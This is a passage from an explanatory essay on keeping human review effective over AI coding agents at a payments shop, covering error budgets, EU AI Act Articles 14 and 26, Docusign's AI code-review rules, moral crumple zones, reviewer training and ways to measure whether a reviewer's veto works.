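
Google's engineers used an error budget to stop releases without anyone having to refuse a colleague. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes a long-running conflict between developers, who want to release new features, and the engineers who keep services running, who want fewer changes. To settle it, the two sides agree in advance on how much failure a service may have in a given period, and releases continue until the service has used up that amount.

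The shop could decide that its own software may cause at most 0.1% of payments to fail in any four weeks. At 20,000 payments an hour, it handles 13.44 million in four weeks, so the budget is 13,440 failures. A bad release that makes 5% of payments fail for two hours uses up 2,000 of them, or 15%. A complete outage would use up the whole budget in 40 minutes.

When the error budget is used up, ordinary releases stop. A sample policy in Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) exempts security fixes and the most urgent repairs, and refers disputes about the budget to the chief technology officer. The release manager doesn't have to argue that Tom Brandt's change is bad, or fear his reaction, because Brandt's team agreed to the limit when nobody had a deadline to meet.

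Error budgets also run out faster when agents make more changes. If 25 changes a day use up the shop's budget in four weeks, 52 changes a day of the same quality will use it up in less than two. This gives the developers their own reason to make fewer or better changes.

But the budget stops releases only after the damage is done, and it counts only failures that someone has thought to measure. The shop could add a second budget for refunds that break its rules, such as split refunds, but only Fischer's veto could stop the first one. Managers can also weaken a budget by raising the permitted failure rate in a bad month, so a change to the limit should go through the same appeal as a change to the code.

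### Article 14 as a specification

The EU's AI Act contains a useful list of what a person needs to be able to do to oversee an AI system. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
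- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

If someone stops an agent halfway through converting a shop's payments from euros to cents, half the amounts will be in the wrong unit. To stop safely, the agent has to finish or undo the current batch, and somebody has to design that procedure before the migration begins.

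Article 14 covers systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Like the Act's logging duty, it doesn't cover coding agents as such, and it doesn't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law in force since 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

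The shop can use the list as a specification for knowledge, evidence and the technical power to stop. Article 26 also requires organizations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions an appeal or protection from a manager who resents the delay, so the shop has to provide both itself.

### Docusign's arrangement

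Docusign, which makes software for signing and managing agreements, has more than 1,000 engineers and estimates that AI helped create about three-quarters of its new code. IT Brew's *How Docusign is leaning in on AI (and code review and champions)*, based on an interview with chief technology officer Sagnik Nandy, describes the company's rules. About five senior "champions" wrote them with feedback from some 75 colleagues, roughly one per team. This makes the rules more likely to fit each team's work than if a distant committee had written them. In Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, a vendor survey, companies that let employees influence change management also tended to manage changes more effectively.

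Developers at Docusign label AI-assisted pull requests and must prove that they tested the code before anyone reviews it. The testing rule saves reviewers from spending 20 minutes on code that doesn't run. Docusign also uses mutation testing, in which a program makes small changes to the code and checks whether any test fails. If the program removed the sum from the shop's old refund rule and every test still passed, the team would know that no test covered several requests on one order. Mutation testing would be less useful for the agent's faulty version, which has no sum to remove.

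A custom AI reviewer applies rules such as how code may access databases, and human reviewers remain accountable for what reaches production. Nandy also told IT Brew that "the engineer is still responsible for code". It is unclear from the article how the author and reviewer share that responsibility, who can overrule a refusal, or how much time reviewers get. The article also gives no failure rates.

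### Blame without control

One of Docusign's agents monitors the company's systems for signs of errors and starts a repair without waiting for an engineer to ask. A second agent writes and tests the fix, and then a person reviews it. That reviewer may be the first human to see the change, and would be the obvious person to blame if it failed.

In a highly automated system, the person nearest to a failure can take the blame even if they had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the crew in a confusing situation. The pilots made serious errors, but the design of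 the automation and their training had left them badly prepared.

The same could happen to an engineer who gets 11 minutes per change, can't open the test system and hears about every delay from a manager. If that engineer approves a faulty change, the audit trail will contain their name but not those conditions. In its incident reviews, the shop should also ask who set the review time, who limited access to the evidence and who asked for the deadline. A named approver is still useful, since people tend to take more care over decisions they answer for. But the shop can fairly hold Fischer responsible only for what she could have found and stopped.

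### Training the next reviewers

The shop has five senior engineers who can review payments code. If they stay for six years on average, one leaves about every 14 months. If it takes three years to learn the system well enough to replace them, the shop needs two or three people learning it at any time. A company that hires no junior engineers because agents do their work will not notice the shortage until several reviewers have left.

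People also learn a system by changing it and by having their mistakes explained. An engineer who only forwards an agent's code to Fischer and her comments back to the agent learns little from the code or the comments. The shop could have a junior engineer review some changes first, write down a verdict, and then compare it with Fischer's. This takes some of Fischer's time now, so the shop has to include it in her two hours.

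The senior engineers need practice too. DORA's 2019 report warns against centres of excellence, groups of experts who advise other teams, partly because experts who stop doing the work eventually lose their expertise. The same could happen to someone who only approves agents' changes, so Fischer should keep writing some payments code herself.

### Measuring a veto

A company can measure whether its veto works, but every available figure has an innocent-looking way to go wrong.

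| Measure | A good sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals upheld on appeal | Most refusals stand | Reviewers may refuse only the obvious cases |
| Overrides | Few, each with a name and a reason | There are none if nobody dares to refuse, or if people bypass the rules unrecorded |
| Escaped defects, the faults that reach customers | Fewer per 100 changes | Nobody counts the faults that nobody notices |
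| Planted-defect tests | Reviewers find most of the faults | Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, and people read more carefully when they expect a test |
| Time spent waiting for approval | Short waits for low-risk changes | A short wait may mean that nobody read the change |

The share of refusals that stand can change considerably with the choice of denominator. Suppose the shop's reviewers refuse 24 changes in a month, the authors appeal six, and the head of payments overrules two. The shop could report that 22 of 24 refusals stood (92%) or that the reviewers won four of six appeals (67%). It should report both figures and read the two cases the reviewers lost.

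Waiting times are just as ambiguous. *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, by Faros AI, which sells software that measures engineering work, reports a 441% increase in the median time that pull requests spend in review, based on data from 22,000 developers. Reviewers may be reading more carefully, or changes may be sitting in longer queues, and even accurate timestamps can't show which. DORA suggests measuring waits separately for low-, medium- and high-risk changes, which would at least show whether a spelling correction waits as long as a change to the login.

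None of these figures measures whether a reviewer can resist pressure. The shop could test this with a drill twice a year. A colleague plants a fault in a payments change on a test copy of the repository, and a manager who knows about the exercise asks the reviewer to approve the change before a deadline. The reviewer knows that drills happen, but not when. If the reviewer finds the fault and refuses, the manager tries to get the change merged anyway, by asking another engineer, editing the list of owners or filing an appeal. The shop then fixes any route that let the fault through.
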